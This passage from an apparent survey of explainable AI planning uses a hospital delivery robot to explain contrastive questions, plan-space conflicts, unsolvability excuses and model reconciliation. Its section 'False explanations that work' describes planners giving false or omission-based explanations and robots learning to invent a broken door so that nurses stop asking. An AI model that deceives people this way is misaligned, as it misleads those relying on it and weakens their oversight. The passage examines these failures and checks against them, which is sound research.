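| Why did you do that? | Why load first? | The later action that depends on it: unload needs the medicine |
| Why didn't you do something else? | Why not use the service door? | A comparison with a plan that uses the door |
| Why is your plan better than mine? | Why is the corridor cheaper? | The cost of both plans |
| Why can't you do that? | Why is no delivery possible? | The obstacle that rules out every plan |
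| Why do I need to replan now? | Why is the robot planning again after load? | The fact that changed: somebody took the medicine |
| Why don't I need to replan? | Somebody has unlocked the door, so why carry on? | The remaining actions don't depend on the door |

Naming the later action helps most when a plan is long. Fox and her colleagues mention a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because the network would have no flexibility left during the evening peak. In a three-step plan, the user can see such links herself, so if she asks "why did you do that?", she probably means that she would have done something else.

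A trace of the planner's search answers few of these questions. When A* solved the robot's task with the heuristic $h^{\max}$, it reached the state {at-pharmacy, door-unlocked} but never expanded it, because the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost was 8, and the corridor plan cost only 6. The trace contains no service-door plan to show the nurse. It does contain a lower bound of 8 on the cost of such a plan, but 3 of that is a heuristic estimate, which means nothing to her. Fox and colleagues also reject the answer that an action brought the planner closer to the goal, because it states the obvious.

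Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, studied which questions people actually ask. They showed 15 people from outside the field three animated plans: a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants watched each animation until they had no more questions. They wrote down 168, of which 157 were "why" questions, 6 were "what" questions and 5 were "how" questions. The researchers sorted them into these groups:

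| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why does the plan use action A? | 75 |
| Why does it use A at this point, rather than B? | 35 |
| Why does it not use A? | 17 |
| Why does A come before B, or after it? | 10 |
| Why does it use A outside a certain period? | 6 |
| Why does it use A at this time, rather than earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why does it not use A within a certain period? | 2 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

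Krarup and his colleagues conclude that about 90% of the questions were contrastive, meaning they had the form "why A rather than B?". This figure depends on how they read the largest group, questions of the form "why does the plan use A?". These name no alternative, so the researchers added "rather than not using it" themselves.

The instructions may also have influenced the results. For two of the animations, participants could ask only about decisions or actions in the plan. But 65 of the 67 questions about the other animation were "why" questions too, so the instructions can't explain the whole pattern. A bigger limitation is that the researchers had explained the tasks in detail beforehand. When engineers introduced a planner for automated drilling, users first asked how its model worked, and asked about particular actions later, once they trusted it. A nurse in her first week with the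 robot may therefore ask different questions from these participants.

### From a question to a second plan

Philosophers and planning researchers call the alternative in a contrastive question the foil. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that the foil can be a complete plan or only part of one. The foil in "Why not use the service door?" is partial, since it covers every plan that contains go-door. A good answer must show that no such plan exists or that none would be better than the original.

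Krarup and colleagues find the answer by having the planner solve a second task:

1. The user asks a question, such as "why is go-door not in the plan?".
2. A program turns the question into a constraint $\varphi$, here "the plan must contain go-door".
3. The program builds the constraint into the planning task $\Pi$. Any plan for the new task, $\Pi \times \varphi$, is a plan for $\Pi$ that also satisfies $\varphi$.
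4. The same planner solves the new task.
5. The program shows the two plans side by side and highlights the differences.

The third step is a compilation, which expresses the constraint in ordinary PDDL so that the planner needs no changes. To force go-door into the plan, the program adds a fact, done-go-door, which is false at the start. Only go-door can make it true:

```
(:action go-door
  :parameters ()
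  :precondition (and (at-pharmacy) (door-unlocked))
  :effect (and (at-ward) (not (at-pharmacy))
               (done-go-door)
               (increase (total-cost) 2)))
```

The program also adds the new fact to the goal:

```
(:goal (and (delivered) (done-go-door)))
```

The plan load, go-corridor, unload no longer reaches the goal, because done-go-door stays false. The planner returns open-door, load, go-door, unload at a cost of 9, compared with 6 for the original plan. The nurse can see that the new plan costs 3 more because opening the door adds 5, while the drive costs 2 less. If she thought the door was already unlocked, she may also notice her mistake when she sees that the new plan starts with open-door. Model reconciliation aims to find and correct such mistaken beliefs directly.

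Other questions need other compilations:

- **Leaving an action out.** For "why use the corridor?", the program adds a fact that is true at the start, makes go-corridor delete it and includes it in the goal. A plan with go-corridor then fails.
- **Replacing an action.** For "why load first, rather than drive?", the program applies go-corridor in the initial state and asks the planner to continue from the result, {at-ward}. This is a dead end, so no plan exists.
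- **Changing the order.** The action that should come first makes a new fact true, and the other action has that fact as a precondition.
- **Changing the time.** The program adds a fact that is true only during the chosen period, and makes it a condition of the action.

Fox and her colleagues noticed a problem with replacing an action in the middle of a plan. If the nurse asks why a robot didn't drive to another room first, the planner may send it there, bring it straight back and carry on with the original plan. Forbidding a return to the earlier state doesn't fully prevent this, because the robot may rejoin the old plan a few steps later. In that case, they suggest telling the nurse how much worse the detour makes the plan.

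Users can only ask about what the model contains. The nurse can't ask why the robot didn't take the lift, because the model has no action for it. "Why did it take so long?" also can't be translated directly into a constraint, although a user can approximate it by asking for earlier and earlier deliveries.

### The cost of asking

An extra constraint can make a task harder to solve, and few users will wait long for an answer. Krarup and colleagues therefore measured planning times on 12 competition tasks from three domains where actions have durations. For each task, they randomly generated ten questions of each of the seven contrastive kinds, 840 in total. They gave the planner POPF three minutes per question, or six for one slow task.

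The median increase in planning time was below four seconds for every task, but the comparison excludes 86 questions for which POPF found no plan. Thirty of these required a plan without a particular action, which may have been essential.

Individual questions could have a much larger effect. One task, about stacking crates in depots, originally took 245 seconds. One question added 117 seconds, while another reduced the time to almost nothing. A constraint can slow planning by ruling out the plans that are easiest to find, or speed it up by blocking unpromising branches that the planner would otherwise explore.

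In another experiment, Krarup and his colleagues added up to 12 constraints to each of 30 tasks, one at a time. With all 12 added, POPF solved 20 of the tasks within five minutes. It failed on three by the fifth constraint. Failures usually followed one particularly difficult constraint rather than a steady build-up. All these questions were randomly generated, so the results show how long answers take but not whether the answers are useful.

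### When the alternative is a poor one

The comparison can mislead if the planner doesn't guarantee optimal plans. Suppose such a planner first returns the service-door plan, at a cost of 9. The nurse asks why the robot doesn't use the corridor. When forced to include go-corridor, the planner returns load, open-door, go-corridor, unload, at a cost of 11. The corridor now appears to cost 2 more than the service door, although the best corridor plan costs 3 less.

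Repeated questioning can correct this. The nurse may notice that the robot unlocks a door it never uses, and ask why. The program keeps go-corridor in the plan and now forbids open-door. The only simple plan left is load, go-corridor, unload, at a cost of 6. Every plan for a restricted task is also a plan for the original one, so this lower-cost plan proves that the first plan was not optimal.

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) describes such sequences of questions as a way to refine the hypothetical model until the user gets a satisfying answer. Krarup and his colleagues observe that a user can reach any valid plan by adding enough constraints, but in the worst case she has to specify every action herself, which is the planner's job. She also has to notice that something is wrong, which is much harder in a plan with 200 actions than in one with four.

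The experiments offer better support for the method. On the harder tasks, many of the random questions led to better plans than the original. In the depot task, one question led to a plan 85 time units shorter than the original, which took 256. An imperfect planner can therefore produce evidence against its own first plan as well as for it. Krarup and his colleagues recommend that the system acknowledge a better alternative and explain which differences improved the plan. If the planner finds no alternative, their program reports only that, since the planner may have run out of time.

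An optimal planner would remove the problem for the medicine robot. It could even supply a certificate that no plan with go-door costs less than 9. Krarup and his colleagues do not rely on optimal planning because they also want to explain plans with durations and numeric quantities, and finding optimal plans for such tasks is undecidable in general.

Even an optimal planner can satisfy a request in a pointless way. In one example, two warehouse robots move pallets between shelves, and the original plan takes 20 minutes. The user asks why a robot didn't prepare a certain shelf, so the planner produces a plan that includes this action. The new plan takes 23 minutes, and neither robot uses the shelf after it is prepared. A stricter compilation requires the added action to contribute to a goal. The planner then finds a 29-minute plan in which a robot puts a pallet on the shelf and immediately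 picks it up again.

A series of such plans may never reveal the real reason. Fox and her colleagues asked why one of two planetary rovers, Rover0, had taken a rock sample. Without that action, the plan took 63 time units instead of 53, and Rover1 did all the work. When they required Rover0 to do something, the planner added a single pointless drive. When they required Rover0 to achieve a goal other than taking that sample, the planner found no plan. The reason, which was in the problem file, was that Rover0 couldn't reach the soil that needed sampling and didn't carry the right camera. None of the three replies mentioned this, so the user would have had to infer it.

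### Wishes that conflict

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) point out in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* that a single alternative plan may also differ from the original in ways unrelated to the question. In the alternative plan, for example, the robot opens the door before loading. The nurse might conclude that the service door requires this order, but the plan load, open-door, go-door, unload has the same plan cost. Eifler and her colleagues therefore look for what all the alternatives have in common.

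Their method is for tasks in which the user may have to give up some of her wishes. Such a task has a set of wishes $G^{soft}$, a budget $b$ for the total cost, and hard goals that every plan must achieve. A set of wishes $C$ is a minimal conflict if no plan within the budget fulfils all of $C$, but for every smaller set $C' \subset C$, some plan within the budget fulfils all of $C'$.

Suppose the nurse has three wishes: deliver the medicine, avoid the corridor and keep the service door locked. The minimal conflict depends on the budget:

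| Budget | Minimal conflict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | deliver | The cheapest delivery costs 6. |
| 6 to 8 | deliver, avoid the corridor | A delivery through the service door costs 9. |
| 9 or more | deliver, avoid the corridor, keep the door locked | The robot has no other way to the ward. |

The table shows that with a budget of 8, giving up the locked door would not help, because that wish is not part of the conflict. With a budget of 9, any two of the three wishes are compatible, but no increase in the budget makes all three compatible.

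Each minimal conflict also answers several "why not?" questions. If it consists of the sets $A$ and $B$ together, then every plan satisfies

$$\bigwedge_{g \in A} g \;\Rightarrow\; \neg \bigwedge_{g \in B} g$$

A plan that fulfils every wish in $A$ must give up at least one wish in $B$. If the nurse asks why the robot doesn't avoid the corridor, the answer with a budget of 8 is that the robot then couldn't deliver the medicine. With a budget of 9, she would have to give up either the delivery or the locked door.

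### Finding the conflicts

A wish to avoid an action becomes a goal fact in the same way as in Krarup's compilation. A program can then find all the minimal conflicts by starting with every wish and removing them one at a time:

1. Ask a planner whether any plan within the budget fulfils the whole set.
2. If not, remove one wish in every possible way and test each of the smaller sets.
3. Stop wherever a set can be fulfilled, since all its subsets can be too.
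4. Report each impossible set whose smaller sets are all possible.

With a budget of 8, the planner finds that the nurse's three wishes are incompatible, so the program tests each pair. Only "deliver" and "avoid the corridor" fail together. The plans for the other two pairs show that each wish is possible alone, so the program needs only four calls to the planner.

The opposite strategy starts with no wishes and adds them. With a budget of 9, it needs eight calls, because it tests every smaller set before it reaches the conflict among all three wishes. This strategy works better when even small sets are impossible. In the worst case, the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of wishes under both strategies. Ten wishes have 1,024 subsets, and showing that a subset is impossible can require an exhaustive search.

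Eifler and colleagues save some of this work by reusing what the planner learns about dead ends. If it has proved that a state can't lead to a goal, the proof also holds for any set of wishes that includes that goal. They report that finding all the conflicts is reasonably feasible on adapted competition tasks. Answering a single question is considerably easier, because the program makes the wish being asked about a hard goal and has fewer wishes left to combine.

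*Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) reports new algorithms that far outperform the earlier ones. They also handle wishes written in linear temporal logic, such as "never be at the ward without medicine", with little extra computation. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) builds the analysis into a tool that lets users revise their wishes between plans without having to put a number on the value of each wish.

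A user may also want to know which wishes to give up. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which uses language models to discuss such conflicts with users, defines a minimal correction as a set of wishes whose removal makes the rest possible, while removing only some of them would not. Each correction must include at least one wish from every minimal conflict.

Suppose the budget is 8 and a technician also wants the robot to drive through the service door, to test a sensor there. This creates two new conflicts. The test is incompatible with the locked door, and delivering by that route costs 9. The three minimal corrections are:

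- Give up the delivery and the test.
- Give up the delivery and the locked door.
- Give up avoiding the corridor and the test.

Only the last one gets the medicine to the ward. The program treats all three as equally good, so somebody still has to decide which wishes matter most.

Eifler and her colleagues note that the definition of a conflict applies unchanged to plans outside classical planning. The search needs only a yes-or-no answer on whether each set of wishes can be fulfilled, and dropping a wish must never make a set harder to fulfil.

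For probabilistic tasks, we can ask whether some policy fulfils the wishes with at least a chosen probability. Suppose a bed blocks the corridor on one trip in ten, and the robot can't tell in advance. With a budget of 9, "deliver with probability at least 0.95" conflicts with "keep the door locked". If the nurse accepts a probability of 0.9, the two wishes are compatible.

Tasks with numeric quantities are harder, because a planner can't always determine whether a plan exists. If the program treats every timeout as proof that no plan exists, it may report conflicts that aren't real.

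### When there is no plan at all

On the day the corridor is closed for cleaning and nobody has the key to the service door, the model has neither go-corridor nor open-door, so no delivery is possible. A certificate can prove this, but Krarup and his colleagues find certificates unsatisfying as explanations. The survey of planning in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) includes a more practical question: what changes to the current state would make the task solvable?

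In 2010, Göbelbecker and colleagues addressed this question with answers they called excuses, which Krarup and colleagues describe as counterfactual changes to a task that make it solvable. For the robot, one small change is to make door-unlocked true in the initial state. The plan load, go-door, unload then works at a cost of 4, and the nurse knows she has to find somebody with a key.

An ordinary planner can search for such changes if the task includes extra actions that each change one fact. The planner may use these actions only before the robot's first action, and each has a very high cost, say 1,000, so the lowest-cost plan makes as few changes as possible.

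The modeller has to restrict which facts the planner may change, because otherwise the smallest change can be useless. Making delivered true would reach the goal without moving the robot. Making at-ward true while at-pharmacy remains true would put the robot in both places at once, so it could load and unload without driving. That plan would cost 1,002, less than the 1,004 for unlocking the door.

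An excuse that adds door-unlocked to the initial state gives a condition that somebody has to bring about before the robot sets off. A language model that makes the same change just to satisfy the planner leaves the file with a false description of the door.

Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, explain instead where every attempt gets stuck. Their method uses landmarks, here the facts that every plan must make true. An unsolvable task has no plans from which to work out useful landmarks, so the method first simplifies the task:

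1. Remove facts from the model until the task has a plan.
2. Work out the landmarks of the simplified task and the order in which a plan must reach them.
3. Restore the missing facts and look for a landmark that the robot can no longer reach.

If the program removes door-unlocked from the robot's model, go-door needs only at-pharmacy, so the plan load, go-door, unload becomes valid. Its landmarks are has-medicine, at-ward and delivered, in that order. When the program restores door-unlocked, the robot can still load the medicine but can't reach the ward. The nurse already knows that the robot can't deliver the medicine, so the program explains that the robot has to get to the ward first and can't because the door is locked.

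The explanation is sound because removing facts only removes conditions. Any plan for the full task would also solve the simplified one, so it would have to reach the same landmarks.

Sreedharan and colleagues designed the method for tasks that include advice from a user. If the nurse asks for a delivery that avoids the corridor and keeps the door locked, the planner faces the same obstacle as on the day of the cleaning. The explanation then shows her which step her request made impossible.

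Tasks that mix discrete actions with continuous change are harder to explain. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* argues that an excuse may not be enough to understand why such a task has no plan. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* explains the lack of a plan by identifying a waypoint that can't be reached. A waypoint is similar to a landmark: it is a region of states that every valid plan must pass through, such as the only doorway between a rover and its goal.

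## Explaining a plan to someone with a different model of the task

A comparison between two plans convinces a user only if she accepts the costs in it. Suppose a nurse believes that the service door is unlocked and that load costs 2. In her model, the plan through the service door (load, go-door, unload) costs 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and the robot's plan (load, go-corridor, unload) costs 2 + 4 + 1 = 7. If the robot reports that the best plan through the service door costs 9, the report contradicts her total of 5 without showing her which of her beliefs is wrong.

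Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues argue in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) that people often need an explanation because their model of the task differs from the planner's. They call an explanation that refers only to the planner's model a "soliloquy", which may satisfy an engineer who knows the planner well but not most other users. They propose correcting the user's model until the planner's plan is optimal in it, which they call model reconciliation. Showing that the plan is valid would not be enough, because a user may already agree that it works but think another plan is better.

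### Which corrections count as an explanation

Chakraborti and his colleagues compare two models by turning each into a set of statements, such as "door-unlocked is true at the start" or "load costs 2". Each correction to the user's model either adds a statement from the planner's model or removes one that the planner's model doesn't contain, so it always makes the user's model more like the planner's.

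Let $M^R$ be the planner's model and $M^H$ the user's. $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, which is infinite if the plan is invalid there, and $C^*_M$ is the lowest cost of any plan in $M$. The plan $\pi^*$ is optimal in $M^R$. A set of corrections that turns $M^H$ into $\widehat{M}$ is an explanation if

$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) - C^*_{\widehat{M}} \;<\; C(\pi^*, M^H) - C^*_{M^H}$$

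The plan must look less wasteful to the user than before. If the left-hand side is zero, the plan is optimal in her corrected model and the explanation is complete. Counting a changed cost as a single correction, the nurse's two mistakes give four possible models:

| What she learns | Cost of the robot's plan | Best plan in her model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | load, go-door, unload (5) | 2 |
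| Load costs 1 | 6 | load, go-door, unload (4) | 2 |
| The door is locked | 7 | load, go-corridor, unload (7) | 0 |
| Both | 6 | load, go-corridor, unload (6) | 0 |

Telling her that the door is locked is enough to explain the plan. She can keep believing that load costs 2, because the robot has to load on every delivery and her mistake adds the same amount to both routes. Telling her only the true cost of load would not explain the plan, because the difference in cost between the routes would still be 2.

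Chakraborti and his colleagues define four kinds of explanation:

| Kind | Content | For this nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | All differences between the models | The door is locked and load costs 1. |
| Plan patch | The differences in the actions that the plan uses | Load costs 1. |
| Minimally complete | The smallest set that makes the plan optimal in the user's model | The door is locked. |
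| Minimally monotonic | The smallest set that does so and that no later correction can overturn | The door is locked. |

The plan patch fails here because the robot's plan never uses the service door, so it leaves out the one fact that matters.

The last two kinds of explanation are the same for this nurse, but Chakraborti and his colleagues give an example in which they differ. The mobile robot Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, and tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this wonders why the robot picks up a block, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down, instead of driving as soon as it has the block. The smallest complete explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. If she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because she doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers the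 torso. The monotonic explanation is that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the arm lowers it. If she then learns that driving also requires a tucked arm, the plan still looks right.

### Searching through models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program searches a graph in which every node is a whole planning task:

1. Start with the user's model and no corrections.
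2. Solve the current model with an optimal planner. If the robot's plan is as cheap as the best plan there, return the corrections made so far.
3. Otherwise, create a new model for each possible further correction, and continue with a model that has the fewest corrections.

Ten differences give up to 1,024 models. To save time, the search first tries corrections that affect an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the user would prefer. The correction about the lock is one of these because the nurse's preferred plan includes go-door, which requires door-unlocked.

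The search for a monotonic explanation instead starts with the planner's model and puts the user's mistakes back. It looks for the largest set of mistakes for which the plan stays optimal whichever of them the user keeps. The remaining differences between the two models form the explanation. Once a set of mistakes makes the plan suboptimal, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. In four block-stacking tasks with ten differences, it expanded between 32 and 128 of the 1,024 possible models.

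Chakraborti and his colleagues tested both searches on four tasks from each of three domains. They simulated the user's models by deleting preconditions and effects at random, so the results show how fast the searches are but not how well they deal with mistakes people really make.

| Domain | All differences | In the plan's actions | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
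| BlocksWorld | 10 | 4–8 | 2–3 (12–127 s) | 3–5 (305–1,101 s) |
| Rover | 10 | 9–10 | 1–2 (13–105 s) | 1–2 (2,018–3,801 s) |
| Logistics | 5 | 5 | 4–5 (71–100 s) | 4–5 (9–14 s) |

In Rover, the user needs only one or two corrections instead of ten. In Logistics, the user needs nearly all of them, so the search gains little over listing every difference. Search time also grows steeply with the number of differences. For one BlocksWorld task, it rose from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten, which is too long for a nurse to wait.

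Finding an optimal plan for every model takes most of this time, so Chakraborti and his colleagues also tried a faster test. It accepts a model if the robot's plan is valid in it, if either that plan's cost has fallen or the user's preferred plan no longer works, and if each action in the robot's plan contributes something. This test can accept an explanation too early. Suppose the nurse also believes that open-door costs only 1. Once she learns that the door is locked, her preferred plan fails and the test accepts the explanation. But in her model, load, open-door, go-door, unload now costs 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is still less than the corridor plan's 7. She also needs to hear that open-door costs 5.

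A logical method is often much faster. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, translate both models into formulas, as a SAT-based planner does, and measure a plan's cost by its number of actions. To explain why a plan with $n$ actions is optimal, they need the user's model to imply

$$\neg g_0 \land \neg g_1 \land \dots \land \neg g_{n-1}$$

where $g_t$ means that the goal is true after $t$ actions. To find the smallest set of corrections that achieves this, the program collects conflicts in the same way as the one that repairs domain models from example plans. A SAT solver checks after each round whether a shorter plan is still possible in the user's model.

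Vasileiou and his colleagues compared this method with the 2017 search on 12 tasks, with a 25-minute limit. When they deleted several preconditions and effects from every action in the user's model, the older search finished none of the tasks, while theirs finished all 12, taking between 0.2 and 137 seconds. Their method isn't always faster. When every action was missing one precondition and one effect, it took 125 seconds on one BlocksWorld task, compared with 9.5 for the older search.

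### Doing what the user expects

The robot can sometimes avoid explaining its plan by choosing one that already makes sense to the user, which researchers call an explicable plan. Suppose the nurse's colleague knows that the door is locked but believes that opening it costs 1, when it actually costs 5. She expects the plan load, open-door, go-door, unload, which costs 5 in her model, compared with 6 for the corridor. The robot can follow that plan without an explanation, at a true cost of 9, or it can take the corridor at a cost of 6 and tell her the true cost of opening the door.

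Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner weigh the two options. It chooses a plan $\pi$ and a set of corrections $E$ together. The plan must be valid in the planner's model and optimal in the corrected user's model, and the choice minimises

$$|E| + \alpha \,\bigl(C(\pi, M^R) - C^*_{M^R}\bigr)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how many corrections one unit of extra cost is worth. For the colleague, the service-door plan scores $0 + 3\alpha$ and the corridor plan scores 1. The robot therefore goes through the door if $\alpha$ is below 1/3 and explains itself if $\alpha$ is above 1/3.

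Even with $\alpha = 0$, the robot may have to explain something. The first nurse expects the robot to drive through a door that is in fact locked. No plan is both valid for the robot and optimal in her model, so the robot can't satisfy her without making at least one correction to her model.

Chakraborti and his colleagues demonstrated a similar case with a search robot in a damaged building, whose human commander still has the old map. The direct route is blocked. The robot can go through a gap where a wall has collapsed, but explaining this plan takes three corrections to the commander's map. Clearing rubble from a passage the commander knows about has a higher plan cost but takes only one correction. Across a set of such maps, the robot's own best plan had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections. A compromise plan had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, and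 the plan the commander expected had a cost of 16 and needed none.

A silent detour makes sense when communication is difficult, as it is for a robot in a collapsed building or a rover on Mars. The case for it is weaker in a hospital. The formula covers only one plan at a time, so it leaves out the fact that the colleague needs to learn the true cost of opening the door only once, while the detour adds 3 to the cost of every delivery.

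This method also searches through models, and in two adapted competition domains it took between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when the models had ten differences. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, report that later work made such planning computationally no harder than classical planning. Classical planning is still hard in the worst case, but the later approach allows the robot to choose its plan and explanation together.

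### Guessing what the user believes

All these calculations need the user's model, but users such as nurses don't write down their beliefs in PDDL. Chakraborti and his colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a robot would have to learn this model, but they assumed it was given so they could concentrate on the explanations. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that help people in daily life, because supplying an entire mental model is cumbersome for the user.

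If she asks "why not load, go-door, unload?", she presumably believes that this plan would deliver the medicine, although it fails in the planner's model. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025), which treats model reconciliation as a problem about knowledge and belief, calls for an explanation in this situation, where a sequence of actions reaches a goal according to the user's theory but not the agent's.

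The robot can't tell from the question what she believes, though. She may think the door is unlocked, or she may know it is locked but think the robot can push through it. The 2020 survey describes one remedy, which is to look for an explanation that works for every model in a set of possible ones. The robot would tell her that the door is locked and that it can't pass through a locked door. She needs only one of these facts, whichever mistake she made, so uncertainty about the user makes explanations longer. The same method can produce one explanation for several users with different beliefs.

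Some possible models are more likely than others. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, attach a weight to each belief that the user may hold. The probability of a state of affairs $\omega$ in her eyes is then

$$P(\omega) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i \,:\, \omega \text{ satisfies belief } i} w_i\Bigr)$$

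where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If "the door is unlocked" has a weight of 2 and is the only belief in question, its probability is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. The corridor is the better route only if the door is locked, so she gives the robot's choice a probability of 0.12.

An explanation has to raise this probability. Vasileiou and his colleagues measure the increase as "explanatory gain", the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. "The door is locked" raises the probability from 0.12 to 1, a gain of about 3.1. An explanation that she finds incredible may not help, so their full score also adds a fraction of the probability she assigns to the explanation itself. If the explanation contradicts something she believes, it must also identify a belief she should give up. Someone still has to supply the weights, and Vasileiou and his colleagues suggest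 that past interactions could provide an approximate model of the user.

A robot that starts without the user's model can also learn about it by asking her questions, as *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) describes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* instead uses a language model to compare the user's question with the robot's data and predict where the two models differ. Nobody then has to write out the user's model, and the robot can explain things other than why its plan is optimal. If the prediction is wrong, however, the robot would explain something the nurse already knows and leave her real mistake uncorrected.

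### When the user is right

Model reconciliation normally assumes that the planner's model is correct. Suppose a nurse has just seen a porter park a bed across the corridor. She expects the robot to open the service door, but it heads for the corridor. The program finds that her model and the planner's differ on go-corridor, and tells her that the corridor can be used. Under model reconciliation's definition, this is a complete explanation, because the corridor plan would be optimal in her model if she believed this.

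She won't believe it, but the explanation is still useful in a way the definition doesn't measure, because it shows her which false assumption the robot is relying on. Chakraborti and his colleagues mention in their 2017 paper that the user may dispute the explanation, and that this could lead to a change in the robot's model.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) builds such an exchange into its method, because neither side is likely to start with a complete model. The robot's model is in PDDL, and a language model handles the conversation, which either the robot or the person can start when something doesn't fit. If the nurse mentions the bed, the robot should change its plan. However, a system that accepts corrections from users can also accept wrong ones. If the nurse wrongly believes that the service door is unlocked,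 the nurse would change the initial state to match, and the planner would send the robot to a locked door.

### Users who can't find the best plan

Even a user with the right model may not recognise the best plan. The definition of a complete explanation assumes that once her model is right, she can work out for herself that no better plan exists. This is easy with three actions, but expecting it for a hospital with 30 rooms is as unrealistic as expecting her to check an optimality certificate by hand.

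Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati saw signs of this problem when they tested their balanced plans on 27 people, who played the commander in the damaged building. Participants won 50 points for correctly judging whether a route was the best one, and lost 20 for a wrong answer and 5 for requesting an explanation. When the route was optimal on their own map, and so in theory needed no explanation, they still asked for one about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to people not being optimal planners.

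A less demanding standard is to show only that the user's alternative is no better than the planner's plan, as in answers to contrastive questions. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* questions whether explanations need optimal plans at all.

The survey also describes methods that find the simplest version of the planner's model that can answer the user's question. For the question about the service door, the model would need only the door, the lock and the two places, and could leave out lifts and batteries. The explanation must also use words that the user understands. This is difficult if the planner has learned its own internal representation of the task, in which nothing corresponds to "locked". *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) mentions methods by which a machine learns to translate its explanations into an agreed vocabulary.

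People do not always prefer the shortest explanation. Several explanations can be equally short, and the survey cites a study in which users valued some of them more than others. The search can account for these preferences by giving each correction its own weight, if the appropriate weights are known.

### False explanations that work

A program that can calculate which beliefs would make a user accept a plan can include false beliefs among them. The 2017 method prevents this by allowing only corrections that agree with the planner's model. If a designer removes that restriction, the same search can return lies.

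A false explanation can be shorter than a true one. The nurse who believes that the door is unlocked, that load costs 2 and that open-door costs 1 needs two true corrections before the corridor looks best. A single false one, "the service door is out of order", has the same effect. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes a similar case in a rescue operation, where a teammate doesn't understand why someone is taking a long route, and an honest explanation has to mention every pile of rubble that blocks the shorter ones. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to make its user eat healthily.

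The harm may come later, on a day when the corridor is closed. A nurse who thinks the service door is out of order won't look for the key, and the patient may wait for medicine that could have reached the ward. Sreedharan and his colleagues note that people regard some white lies as part of getting along with each other, but leave open whether AI systems should tell any.

A robot can learn to give false explanations without anyone deliberately programming it to. Some methods have no explicit model of the user and instead learn from experience which information makes a robot's behaviour acceptable to people. The 2020 survey points out that such explanations may satisfy users without being true. For example, a hospital robot could learn to give a broken door as the reason for its behaviour, even when no door is broken, because nurses stop asking questions when they hear about one.

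False corrections are easy to detect when the model is explicit, because each correction concerns a single item in the planning task. A separate program can look up the item in the PDDL files and reject the correction if the item isn't there. This check doesn't help if the files are wrong, as they are about the parked bed.

It also misses explanations that mislead by omission. Suppose a faulty planner returns the service-door plan (load, open-door, go-door, unload), which costs 9, as the best plan. Another nurse believes that the corridor costs 10 and that opening the door costs 9, so she expects the corridor plan, which costs 12 in her model, compared with 13 for the service-door plan. If the program tells her only that opening the door costs 5, the service-door plan costs 9 in her model and looks best. The explanation is true, but it leads her to accept a plan that costs 50% more than necessary.

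Requiring a monotonic explanation would have prevented this. Such an explanation must remain valid after every further correction to the user's model, including the correction that the corridor costs only 4, so none exists for a plan that is not optimal in the planner's model. To find out that none exists, the program must check the plan's optimality with something other than the faulty planner, such as an independent planner or a certificate.

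## What studies with people show about explanations and reliance

An explanation can meet every formal definition and still not help the nurse. She may skip or misread it, or accept a bad plan because the explanation sounds competent. Only experiments with people can show which of these happens, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers measured.

### Ratings, understanding, performance and reliance

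The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask participants for ratings, such as how far they trust the system on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers can also test understanding with questions that have a right answer, such as whether a route is the shortest one, or measure task performance by the quality of participants' final decisions. To measure appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, researchers have to compare participants' decisions when the advice is good with their decisions when it is bad.

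That comparison is possible only if the system is sometimes wrong. If every plan is right, a nurse who accepts them all without checking gets a perfect score, and any change to the screen that makes her less careful will look like an improvement.

Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies of AI advice that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Ten of them simply count how often users accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. Another ten use two measures from 2023, for which each participant decides once before seeing the advice and once after:

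$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{user wrong at first, advice right, final decision right}}{\text{user wrong at first, advice right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{user right at first, advice wrong, final decision right}}{\text{user right at first, advice wrong}}$$

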